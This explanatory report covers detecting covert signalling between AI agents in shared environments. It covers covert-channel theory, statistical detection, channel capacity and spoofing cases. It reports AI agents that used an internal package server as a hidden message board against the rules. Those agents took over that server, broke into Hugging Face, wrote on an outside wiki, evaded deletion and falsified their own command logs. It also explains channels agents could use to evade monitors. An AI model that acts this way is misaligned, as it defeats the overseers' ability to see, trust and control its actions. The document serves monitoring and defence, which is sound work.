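# Detecting covert signalling between automated agents in shared environments

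## What a covert signal is and what a detector must decide

Covert signalling is communication through actions that look ordinary to everyone but the recipient. Automated agents are programs that act on their own within a task, such as trading algorithms or AI models that use tools like a web browser. They can signal covertly whenever they share an environment, meaning anything that several agents can both change and observe. Examples include a file server, a wiki, and the order book of an exchange, which is the list of standing offers to buy and sell that traders can see. If two agents have a private understanding of what a change means, one can make that change to send the other a message.

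People have looked for covert signals for decades, under different names. In the 1970s, computer security specialists began looking for programs that leaked data. Competition authorities search bids for signs of a cartel, exchanges search their order records for deceptive trading, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tested detectors on AI agents. Agents often act alike for reasons that have nothing to do with a message, which makes signals hard to detect in all of these fields.

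### Leaking programs and covert channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can use wrong results as evidence for a complaint, but will generally notice nothing if the program passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed the ways he could think of for a program to escape confinement.

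A program can leak data crudely, by writing it into a file that the owner can open later. It can also encode a few bits in the amount of the bill, since the owner has to get a copy. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The leaking program can therefore send one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can read that bit by trying to write to the file. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep the programs in step, they can pass a steady stream of bits. The leaking program can also vary how hard it works the disk, which slows the whole machine by an amount that another program can measure. This path is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

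Lampson used "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. He called files and file locks storage channels, and the bill a legitimate channel. Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists later came to call both storage and timing channels covert, and to use "information hiding" for smuggling extra content into a permitted message. In this wider usage, a covert channel is a path that carries information between parties although nobody meant it for communication.

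A storage channel works through something that one party writes and the other reads, directly or indirectly. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, still defines a *covert storage channel* this way. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives an example from Unix, which refuses to delete a directory that has files in it. A program with access to secrets sends a bit by putting a file into a directory or taking it out. A program without such access reads the bit by trying to delete the directory and seeing whether it succeeds.

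In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. For example, the sender might vary how much of its processor time slice it uses, while the receiver measures how long it waits for its own turn. The two parties need a common clock, which Gligor considers the practical difference between timing and storage channels. Gligor sees no fundamental difference in theory, because replacing the stored marker that shows a bit has been sent with a clock turns a storage channel into a timing channel. Millen jokes that the field never worked out how to separate the two. The distinction still matters somewhat to an investigator, because a stored signal may survive in a file or log, while a timing signal is lost unless somebody recorded the times precisely enough.

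Gligor also repeats the official US criterion, under which a covert channel transfers information "in a manner that violates the system's security policy". Whether a path is covert therefore depends on the policy as well as on how the system works. Two AI agents that work for the same firm may be allowed to coordinate through a shared folder, but agents bidding against each other for a contract are not. Without a statement of which agents may share what information with whom, an investigator cannot tell which paths to look for.

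A covert signal is an action that looks ordinary but conveys something to a particular recipient that others do not read in it. It differs from a covert channel, and either can occur without the other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that used a covert channel when they left notes for one another in a package manager, but many of the notes were in plain words. Lampson's bill is the reverse case, because the channel is official but the amount has a hidden meaning.

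### Four reasons why agents act alike

In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) imagines a procurement platform where AI agents from competing suppliers submit bids. Suppose two agents' bids rise together over a month.

A common cause can make agents behave alike without communication. For example, two suppliers may respond in the same way to a rise in the price of steel. With AI agents, the common cause can also be the model itself. The two suppliers may have rented the same model, and copies of one model often make the same choice, even a strange one, when they face the same facts.

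One agent may also react to the other's public behaviour, by watching the published results of earlier rounds and adjusting its bids to what the other did. Information flows from one agent to the other, but anyone else on the platform could read the same results and draw the same conclusion.

The agents may also have discussed it. If one of them wrote in a supplier forum that bids below 100 were bad for everyone, that was an open message, which anyone reading the forum can find.

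In Ghanem's example of a covert signal, the agents share a convention that lets the phrasing of a bid, its timing or the order of their queries carry the few bits needed to settle who wins the next round. The agents can defend every bid, and no single transcript incriminates them.

The detectors described here target only this last explanation, covert signalling, although the others can do just as much damage. Identical models can all make the same mistake at once, but there is no secret path between them to close. Catching an open message takes a reader more than a statistical test, whereas an overseer can read everything and still miss a covert signal. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, attributes the difference to something that the sender and its partner share and the overseer does not see, such as a key, a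 convention or an instruction. This also helps distinguish a covert signal from a reaction to public behaviour, which is otherwise difficult because a public price can still carry a code. The agents are reacting to public behaviour if any competent observer would take the same information from the price, but the price is a covert signal if the reading depends on a convention that only the pair knows.

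### Collusion and signalling are separate questions

Covert signalling and collusion can each occur without the other, so a detector of covert signals is not necessarily a detector of collusion. Sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message, which economists call tacit collusion, and Denamganaï cites work in which AI pricing agents sustained such prices. In one of Denamganaï's own simulated markets, two sellers shared an incentive because they were to earn a bonus on their combined profit, but their messages stayed neutral and contained no hidden signal. Conversely, Lampson's leaking program signals covertly to its owner, but the two are not fixing a price or rigging a vote.

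Definitions of collusion differ on whether it requires communication. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) reject an earlier definition under which agents collude if they gain together at a victim's expense. They require communication, and would call the behaviour coordination without it. However, they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so two sellers who watch each other's prices and stop undercutting could be colluding under their definition without sending any covert signal. A result about "collusion detection" may therefore not be about hidden messages, depending on the definition used.

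Two practices from financial markets fit neither description well. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. These orders send a false signal to the victims, who must read them as they would any other order for the trick to work. Quote stuffing means sending and cancelling very many orders in a short time, which can slow or confuse other traders. It burdens a shared system much as Lampson's program burdens the disk, except that no partner is timing the delay to extract a message. Neither practice sends a message between confederates, but both leave traces in the order record, in what traders cancel and how fast they send orders, and people who monitor markets have learned to read these traces. Agents that signalled to each other through orders would have to leave traces in the same record.

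### A choice between two hypotheses

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defined the detector's task in the form most later work uses. Steganography is the hiding of a message inside an innocent-looking one, and Cachin starts from a story by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners plan an escape by letter, and a warden who reads every letter will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. The warden must decide whether a letter is innocent (H0) or contains a hidden message (H1), but she does not have to decode it. If innocent letters and letters with hidden messages follow exactly the same probability distribution, reading them gives her no advantage over guessing.

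Ghanem applies this to AI agents, where the evidence consists of messages, tool calls and their timing. Rose and colleagues consider the case of many agents, where H0 is that nobody colludes and H1 is that some group does, but the overseer does not know which group. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 1,013 for ten. H1 therefore includes many alternatives, and Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best against all of them.

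A detector computes a score for each case and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Its recall, which statisticians call power, is the share of real cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so one rate alone reveals little about how well a detector works. In Denamganaï's experiment, an AI monitor that read only one seller's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, so its false-alarm rate and recall were both zero. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody had instructions to collude, but 6 of the 10 in which a pair used a covert code and sent only neutral remarks, so its false-alarm rate was higher than its recall on these markets.

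This second monitor's nine false alarms are partly defensible. The sellers in the supposedly innocent markets talked openly about price floors, which a competition authority might well want to know. The alarms count as false because H1 was a secret arrangement between two particular sellers. Under a different H1, all nine might count as correct detections.

The AUROC measures a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two real cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The real case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks cases, a detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly if its alarm threshold is badly chosen.

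Entropy is the remaining quantity that a reader needs. It measures in bits how unpredictable something is. For a yes-or-no event that happens with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a yes-or-no action limits how much information it can carry. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, an event that happens 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and one that happens 99% of the time has 0.08. If a trading agent cancels 99% of its orders and wants to maintain that rate, it can send at most 0.08 bits per order by choosing whether to cancel, or about 80 bits over a thousand orders.

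### Seventy-five agreements in a hundred rounds

Suppose two agents each choose whether to raise or hold a price in 100 rounds, and they make the same choice in 75 of them. A detector must decide whether there is a channel between them.

If H0 is that both agents flip fair coins independently, they should agree 50 times in 100 on average. The standard deviation is the square root of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 5, so 75 agreements is 5 standard deviations above the average. Independent coin-flippers would agree 75 times or more in about one of every 3.5 million such experiments. An investigator who considered only this H0 would report a channel.

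Now suppose that both agents can see a public cue, such as a news feed that points up or down, and that each independently follows it 85.4% of the time. They agree when both follow the cue and also when both depart from it:

0.854² + 0.146² ≈ 0.729 + 0.021 = 0.75.

We should then expect seventy-five agreements even without a channel. If the cue points each way half the time, each agent still raises about as often as it holds, so examining the agents one by one would not reveal that the coin model was wrong. The investigator can see the cue's influence only by comparing the cue with the actions. Someone who knows the cue has H(0.854) = 0.60 bits of uncertainty about an agent's next choice, instead of one full bit, and this reduction is called mutual information.

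Cachin's model allows for such cues. External events like a news report or the local weather can influence innocent messages, so the warden should compare the two hypotheses given what everybody knows about those events. In the example, the investigator would record the cue, count how often each agent follows it, and calculate the agreement expected from those rates. If the agents had agreed 90 times with the same rates, that would be 15 rounds more than expected, or about 3.5 standard deviations (the standard deviation is now 4.3), and the investigator would again have something to explain. But this works only for cues that somebody thought to record, and two copies of one model may share a habit that appears in no log.

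The other explanations can produce the same 75 agreements in 100 rounds. If one agent repeats its own last move three times in four, and the second always copies the first one's last public move, they will agree in about 75 rounds. If the first agent instead tells the second its next move in half the rounds, whether secretly or in an open message, and both flip coins in the rest, they will agree in 50 rounds because of the message and in about 25 more by luck.

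The total agreement between two agents' moves cannot show what caused it. Copying leaves a match between one agent's move and the other's previous move, and an open message leaves a text. A covert signal leaves no such mark in these counts, so an investigator working from the counts alone can infer one only by ruling out every cue, earlier move and readable message on record as an explanation for the agreement.

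## Listing the places where agents can leave signals

An agent can leave a signal in anything that it can change and another agent can observe. Investigators can rule out signals only in the places they check, so the practical first step is to list these places and note which agents can change or observe each one. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) sets out this list as a table, which is a standard method in computer security.

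### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Kemmerer complained that people had mostly looked for channels ad hoc, which gave little assurance that they had found them all. His method lists the attributes of shared things rather than the things themselves, because one program may only be able to tell whether a file is locked, and another only how big it is. Every attribute gets a row, and every system operation, such as opening or locking a file, gets a column. The analyst then reads the description of each operation and writes M where it can modify an attribute and R where it can reference one, meaning that its result depends on the attribute's value. A row that contains both letters is a candidate for a channel, and the analyst can cross out the rest.

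Some operations reveal a resource indirectly. In one of Kemmerer's examples, logging in reads the password file and updates a list of active users. Someone who can see the list may learn something about the passwords from how it changes, so the analyst also writes an R in the password row for every operation that reads the list. The analyst repeats this step until no new marks appear.

A candidate becomes a channel only if the sender and receiver also have some way to start the exchange and keep their steps in order. The table does not show how they could do this, and Kemmerer admitted that finding a way takes "imagination and insight".

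Kemmerer tried the method on a toy system with eight file operations and found two potential storage channels: whether a file was locked, and which programs had it open. In the second, the sender opens a file or leaves it closed, as in Lampson's signal, but the receiver tries to lock the file instead of writing to it. Kemmerer dismissed the other candidates because the two programs could already communicate legally, the receiver would learn nothing useful, or the sender and receiver were the same program.

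### A matrix for AI agents

Suppose a company runs several AI agents on separate tasks and wants each of them to work alone. They install software from the same package server, they can read and edit a public website, and they take their tasks from one queue. They also share a rate limit, which caps the total number of requests they can send in a minute. The matrix might look like this:

| Attribute | Fetch package | Upload file | Read page | Edit page | Take task | View queue |
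|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package server: contents of files | R | M | | | | |
| Package server: names of files and folders | R | R, M | | | | |
| Package server: stored copies of fetched packages | R, M | | | | | |
| Website: text of pages | | | R | M | | |
| Website: edit history | | | R | M | | |
| Queue: number of tasks waiting | | | | | R, M | R |
| Rate limit: requests left this minute | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M | R, M |

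Every row has both letters, including some that look harmless. Fetching a package can leave a signal because many package servers keep a copy of whatever they fetch, and another agent may be able to tell that the copy is there. The rate limit is worse because every operation counts against it. The sender can use up the remaining requests at an agreed minute to send a 1, or do nothing to send a 0, and the receiver makes one request to see whether it is refused. Gligor calls this a resource-exhaustion channel. The queue offers what Gligor calls an event-count channel, in which the sender takes a task and the receiver reads how many are left.

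Kemmerer's reasons for dismissing a candidate also suggest how to close one. If the company gives each agent its own rate limit, an agent can detect only its own requests. If the company tops the queue up to a fixed number before anybody can look, the agents learn nothing from its length. If the rules allow the agents to discuss their work on the website, a signal hidden in its edit history doesn't matter, because they could have said it openly.

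To fill in a matrix like this, an investigator needs a list of each agent's tools and permissions, the documentation and preferably the source code of every shared service, and a statement of who may talk to whom. Gligor rejects undocumented searches, because an evaluator cannot repeat them, and recommends looking at the code as well as the manuals. Kemmerer gives an example of what an investigator could miss by reading only the manual. According to the manual, any number of programs can have a file open, but a real machine has room for only a limited number, so a sender can use up the space and cause an error that the receiver notices.

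Kemmerer's analysis assumes that one processor runs one program at a time and that the set of operations is fixed. Neither assumption holds for AI agents, which run side by side by the thousand, write their own code, and may acquire permissions as they work. Each new permission adds marks to the matrix, so a matrix from last month may be wrong. The row for the public website is also misleading, because it stands for every site on the internet that an agent can change, and nobody can list them all.

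### How much a channel can carry

Many of these channels are part of the system's normal operation, so an investigator has to decide which ones matter. This depends largely on capacity, the most information that a channel can carry reliably. If noise flips a yes-or-no signal with probability p, whichever way it was sent, the capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p),

where H is the entropy. The receiver sees one bit but remains H(p) bits unsure whether noise has flipped it. With a 10% error rate, H(0.1) is 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits. Naming one agent out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the sender needs 10 / 0.53, or about 19 uses. At an error rate of 40% the same message takes about 340 uses, and only at 50% does the channel carry nothing.

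An ideal code would need 19 uses on average over long messages. A pair that sends each of the ten bits three times and takes the majority needs 30 uses, and still gets the wrong agent about one time in four. Repeating each bit five times takes 50 uses and gives the wrong agent about one time in twelve. A defender should still plan for the ideal code. Gligor goes further, recommending that analysts ignore noise and assume that only the sender and receiver are on the machine, in which case ten uses are enough.

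The speed of a channel is its capacity per use times the number of uses per second, and it varies widely. Gligor calculated that the Unix directory channel carried about half a bit per second on an IBM PS/2. Another channel on the same machine, which worked by filling up the system's table of files, carried about 48. Sending more bits per turn increases the speed only up to a point. In Kemmerer's example of a timing channel, the sender encodes its message in how many microseconds it keeps the processor, and switching between programs takes a millisecond. Sending 1 bit per turn gives 998 bits per second and sending 8 gives 6,369, but sending 12 gives only 2,354, because each additional bit doubles the longest time the sender may have to keep the processor.

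The US government's guidance, set out in Gligor's 1993 guide, told developers to eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they could, slow any that remained to 1 bit per second or less, audit those above 0.1 bits per second, and ignore the rest. Gligor thought these thresholds were poorly justified, and gave two examples where speed was a misleading guide to harm. If the secret is a set of 10,000 satellite images, a channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks only 18 of them in an hour, while a channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. For a key valid for eight hours, Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

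AI agents that coordinate are closer to the encryption key example, because they may need to send very little. If the shared rate limit resets every minute and the signal has a 10% error rate, the channel carries 0.009 bits per second, less than a tenth of the threshold below which developers could ignore a channel under the old guidance. At that rate, an agent can still identify one agent out of 1,000 in about 19 minutes, and four suppliers need only two bits to settle who wins the next round. The guidance also considered each channel separately, although agents can use several at once and combine their capacities, as Gligor noted. A better test for agents is therefore how many bits they would need to do harm, and whether they have time to send them.

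### The message board on OpenAI's package server

The agents in OpenAI's 2026 incident had far more capacity than they needed for a covert signal. OpenAI gave agents in training and testing access to an internal package server, Artifactory, to install software. They needed only to read from this server (R), but their shared credential also let them modify it (M). According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first wrote a file there on 20 April and left the first message on 12 May, when one agent wrote a note asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes the next day and then wrote their own.

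In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. These observations were not escalated. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July server problem did not know that the board existed or what it meant that agents were talking to each other.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and this time they saw that the agents in the test were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down, and after another alarm on 5 July, responders found signs that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI preserved the storage and built a new server, which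 cleared the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

A day later, the agents had a new board, with messages written in directory names instead of files. An analyst whose matrix had a row for file contents but not for directory names would have missed it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe this board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They examined it during six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They also found agents communicating through descriptive fields attached to stored items, and by requesting made-up page names, which the server stored.

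The incident became public because about 700 of these agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's credentials, which led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

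A port sweep, an outage and some odd credential requests set off these alarms, so agents that had only exchanged a few messages would probably have set off none of them. People noticed the communication in late May and again on 27 June, but did not treat it as a reason to stop anything. OpenAI has since begun writing rules that make unauthorised coordination between agents sufficient reason to escalate. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

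OpenAI also reviewed the record with chain-of-thought monitors, which are AI models that read the reasoning other models write down. It had used such monitors elsewhere but not on these tests. The review found that the system OpenAI had deployed by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the agents were remarkably open in their reasoning, and OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors for the review. The result is good evidence that someone should have been monitoring the agents' reasoning, but weaker evidence that the same monitors would catch agents that wrote less down.

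The review also found that such a channel usually begins when one agent leaves a note for its own later use and another finds it, realises that other agents are present, and replies. Kemmerer would dismiss a note that only its writer can read, but on a shared server the writer does not control who reads it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an investigator short of time could start with agents that are stuck on a task.

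### The German wiki

While OpenAI was dealing with its package server, other agents were writing on a website that nobody would have put in a matrix, a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in the past decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four outside researchers published on collusion.wiki on 4 September, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to answer timed questions by searching the web, and they shared answers on the wiki. Their developers had meant them only to read the internet, not to write on it. The researchers think these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

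The researchers could not see the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's logs, so they worked from what wikis make public. Wikis keep edit histories, which the researchers could use to restore pages that the administrator had deleted. The histories also led them to other sites. The earliest attempt they found was on 11 May, on a wiki for practising editing, a day before the first message on OpenAI's package server. The first successful edit of the German wiki was on 24 May, and on 16 June the number of posts jumped as agents began writing to each other directly.

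The wiki's administrator was the first person known to have acted, and was deleting the agents' pages by 19 June. An agent noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and saved a copy under a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The wiki publishes its visitors' network addresses. Addresses connected with OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, and 33 appeared on 26 June. The agents stopped posting on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July.

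From this the researchers concluded that OpenAI had found the wiki and probably stopped the agents. The dates fit, but a visit shows only that somebody looked, and the agents might have stopped because their run had ended. If the researchers are right, people at OpenAI were reading one message board on 26 June, and on 27 June responders there found another and let the run continue. OpenAI's August reports do not mention the wiki. The researchers have put the posts online so others can run statistical tests on them.

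### What the logs must contain

Gligor asks that an audit record identify the sender and receiver as well as show that a channel was used. For AI agents, the record needs to include at least the agent's identity, the time, and any reads, writes and deletions. Each of these was missing or doubtful in at least one of these two cases.

OpenAI's agents shared a credential for the package server, so a log that recorded only the credential would have made them look like a single user. Each agent, and each run of an agent, therefore needs its own identifier. Wijk and colleagues traced messages back to the transcripts of individual agents to find out who had written what. These transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of a run but not for the actions in between, which the investigators had to reconstruct. Approximate times are good enough for working out what happened on a message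 board, but useless for finding a signal in the timing of requests.

Reads matter because a message has a recipient, and a log of writes can show every note on a server without showing whether anybody saw it. If the signal is covert, the notes will look ordinary, and the only clue may be that an agent read an ordinary file at an odd moment. For example, the German wiki's record of visitor addresses is the only public sign that anybody at OpenAI knew about the wiki.

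Deletions matter because a sender can remove a signal once the recipient has read it, and because well-meaning people may delete signals while tidying up. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages on OpenAI's server. They saw no attempt succeed but could not rule out that some did. The German wiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, and another wiki that the agents used keeps those longer than 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. A rule like this is a sensible way to save space, but it could discard edits that carry signals, since two letters are almost enough to identify one of 1,000 agents.

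The operator should also keep the log where the agents cannot reach it. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agent had sometimes run one command and made the record show another. The forgeries they noticed were small, obvious tests, but a careful one would have been harder to spot.

Even with a complete log, the hardest part is telling signals apart from ordinary entries. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 20 million entries on the package server, and could pick out the messages because the agents usually started them with "zz". About 1.2 million entries started this way, most of them fragments of larger files. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also checked the remaining 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, but a covert signal would not look like it. Gligor had found the same difficulty in operating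 systems. It is often impossible to tell from a log whether an operation was used innocently or to signal, and if the sender encrypts the message, its content cannot be read from the log.

Stock markets come closer to having a log of this kind than most computer systems do. Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes the US Consolidated Audit Trail as tracking trading across the country's equity and options markets. The trail follows each order from its arrival through any changes to its cancellation or execution, so regulators can compare orders across exchanges, including those that traders cancelled. It records the sender's orders but not who was watching the order book, so an investigator has to use what traders do next to infer who received a signal.

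The trail's future is uncertain. Atkins (2026), who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote in a letter of August 2026 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*) that the SEC had ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the trail and cut the trail's costs. Looking for signals requires an identifier that stays the same from one order to the next, but not a trader's name. In November the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that created the trail and taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that govern it. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data, and Congress, instead of the industry, would pay for the system. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027.

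## Recognising spoofing from cancelled orders

Investigators can look for spoofing in order records that include cancellations. Spoofing often misleads trading algorithms. Investigators usually have to infer from what happened to the orders whether the trader intended from the start to cancel them. Anyone who suspects an AI agent of making offers it does not intend to honour faces much the same problem.

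### How an order book works

Bids are the offers to buy in an order book, and asks are the offers to sell. A tick is the smallest possible step between two prices. A trader can leave an order in the book at a stated price, or trade at once at the best available price, which is the highest bid when selling or the lowest ask when buying. If not enough is available at that price, the rest of the order trades at the next best price, and so on.

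The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016), from a case against the trader Navinder Sarao, describes the rules on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders see the total number of contracts at each of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, but typically cannot pick out individual orders. Orders at the same price trade in the sequence they arrived, and a trader who enlarges an order goes to the back of the queue.

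Many traders, and many of their algorithms, compare the number of contracts offered for sale with the number others want to buy. They treat a large excess for sale as a sign that the price will fall and trade accordingly, so a large order can move the price even if it is never filled.

### One cycle in copper futures

In 2011 the trader Michael Coscia used two custom-made programs to exploit this reaction. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction and went through one of his trades in copper futures. These prices move in steps of five, called ticks.

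Coscia first placed a small sell order at 32755, above the market price. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750. To other traders' algorithms this looked like growing demand, and he sold five contracts at 32755.

He then did the same in reverse. He placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750, followed by orders to sell 184 contracts in total, at 32770 and then 32765. Supply now seemed plentiful. The price fell, he bought his five contracts at 32750, and his program immediately cancelled the large sell orders.

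Coscia gained one tick on each of five contracts in about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, placing more than 450,000 large orders and making $1.4 million. The large orders put as much as $50 million at risk if somebody accepted them, so the scheme depended on cancelling them before anyone did.

### What Coscia's orders revealed about his intent

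US law has banned spoofing since 2010 and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The trader must have this intent when placing the order. Someone who places an order in good faith and cancels it because the price has changed is not spoofing. Neither is someone who places a fill-or-kill order, which is cancelled unless it can be filled completely and immediately, because that trader wants it filled.

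Investigators can ask traders what they intended, but Cornerstone Research's *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) notes that it may be hard to identify who placed an order, and that someone who places thousands a day may not remember it. A guilty trader can also lie. When investigators asked Coscia why his program protected only the large orders from being filled, he said that was "just how it was programmed".

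The Seventh Circuit therefore relied on circumstantial evidence. On the CME, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. On the Intercontinental Exchange, the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6.

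The programs' design was more direct evidence. Their designer testified that Coscia wanted something that acted "like a decoy", and that the programs would cancel a large order if a short time had passed, part of it had traded, or the small order had traded completely. Coscia argued that he had only intended to cancel under certain circumstances, as honest traders do. But his conditions left a large order little chance of trading in full, because the program cancelled it if nobody accepted it in time and withdrew the rest if somebody accepted part of it. The court thought that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that a jury could easily infer it from the evidence as a whole.

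### Sarao's moving orders

Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London. One of his programs placed four to six very large sell orders, usually starting three or four ticks above the lowest ask, and moved them whenever the price moved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015) describes how he did this on 27 April 2010. He offered 2,700 contracts at prices from $1,200.50 to $1,201.50, when the lowest ask was $1,200.00. The average market order in a sample was for seven contracts. He modified his orders 1,967 times over almost seven minutes, then cancelled them all without selling any contracts, by which time the price was $1,192.00.

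A second program kept Sarao's order at the back of the queue. When other traders placed orders behind his at the same price, the program added one contract to his order, which sent it to the back again.

The first program placed 19,888 orders, and only 90 of them traded even in part. In emails, Sarao told one programmer that he wanted to "spoof [the market] down" and asked for an easy way to vary the size of his orders, because people would notice if he kept using the same sizes. He did not always vary them, and analysts identified one of his techniques by its repeated orders for 188 and 289 contracts.

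Sarao told the UK regulator that he used orders like these to catch sudden jumps in the price. An order three ticks away could do this, because it would trade if the price jumped before the program could move it. But Sarao had also asked for a function that would cancel the rest of a 500-contract order as soon as two contracts had traded. Someone hoping to catch a jump would want the other 498 to trade as well. He later admitted the facts in the consent order. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (2016), reports that he also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

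Sarao was also active on 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged within minutes. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* disputes the regulator's claim that he caused it, on the grounds that he had done the same thing thousands of times. The consent order's claim that he contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book is weaker and easier to defend. His orders made up 20 to 29% of the sell side for over two hours that day. An investigator looking for spoofing doesn't need to settle whether he caused the crash, because the offence requires an intention to cancel, not an effect on the price.

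### Searching a whole market

Investigators in the Coscia and Sarao cases could link each suspicious order to the same trader's other orders, but most researchers cannot, because the data available to them do not identify who placed each order.

Lee, Eom and Park (2013), in *Microstructure-based manipulation*, used complete order and trade records from the Korea Exchange that identified each account. They looked for orders that had little chance of trading but made the order book look lopsided. Roughly half of these orders accompanied day trading. Lee and colleagues found that the traders who placed them made substantial extra profits and preferred volatile, low-priced shares in smaller companies with less transparent management.

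A change in the exchange's rules is the best evidence that these orders were meant to mislead. Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) recount in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* that, until the end of 2001, the exchange published the total volume of orders on each side but showed details for only the five best prices. A spoofer could inflate the total with an order so far from the market price that it was almost certain not to trade. The exchange then stopped publishing totals and showed the ten best prices instead, and the suspicious orders became drastically rarer. Traders with an honest reason for placing such orders would have had less cause to stop.

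Even an account number may not be enough to recognise spoofing, since one person can place the real order from one account and the misleading ones from another. MLex (2025) reports that South Korea's regulator has amended its rules so that the exchange can monitor individuals instead of accounts.

Tao and colleagues had no labelled cases of spoofing, so they started by asking when spoofing is profitable. Suppose a trader wants two shares, and the order book offers one at 10 and another at 11. Buying now costs 21. If the trader waits, all prices move up or down by 1, so the two shares will cost 23 or 19. If the probability of a rise is p, waiting costs 19 + 4p on average, which is also 21 when p is one half.

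Now the trader places a sell order as a spoof while waiting. This lowers p, but with probability q somebody accepts the order, and buying back the extra share then costs 1 more than the trader got for it. The expected cost is

19 + 4p + q.

If the order reduces p to 0.4 and has a 10% chance of trading, the cost is 20.7, so spoofing saves 0.3. The order therefore works best where other traders will react to it but are unlikely to accept it, usually some way from the best price. In 2017 data on ten Toronto stocks, orders away from the best price generally had more influence on price movements than orders at it.

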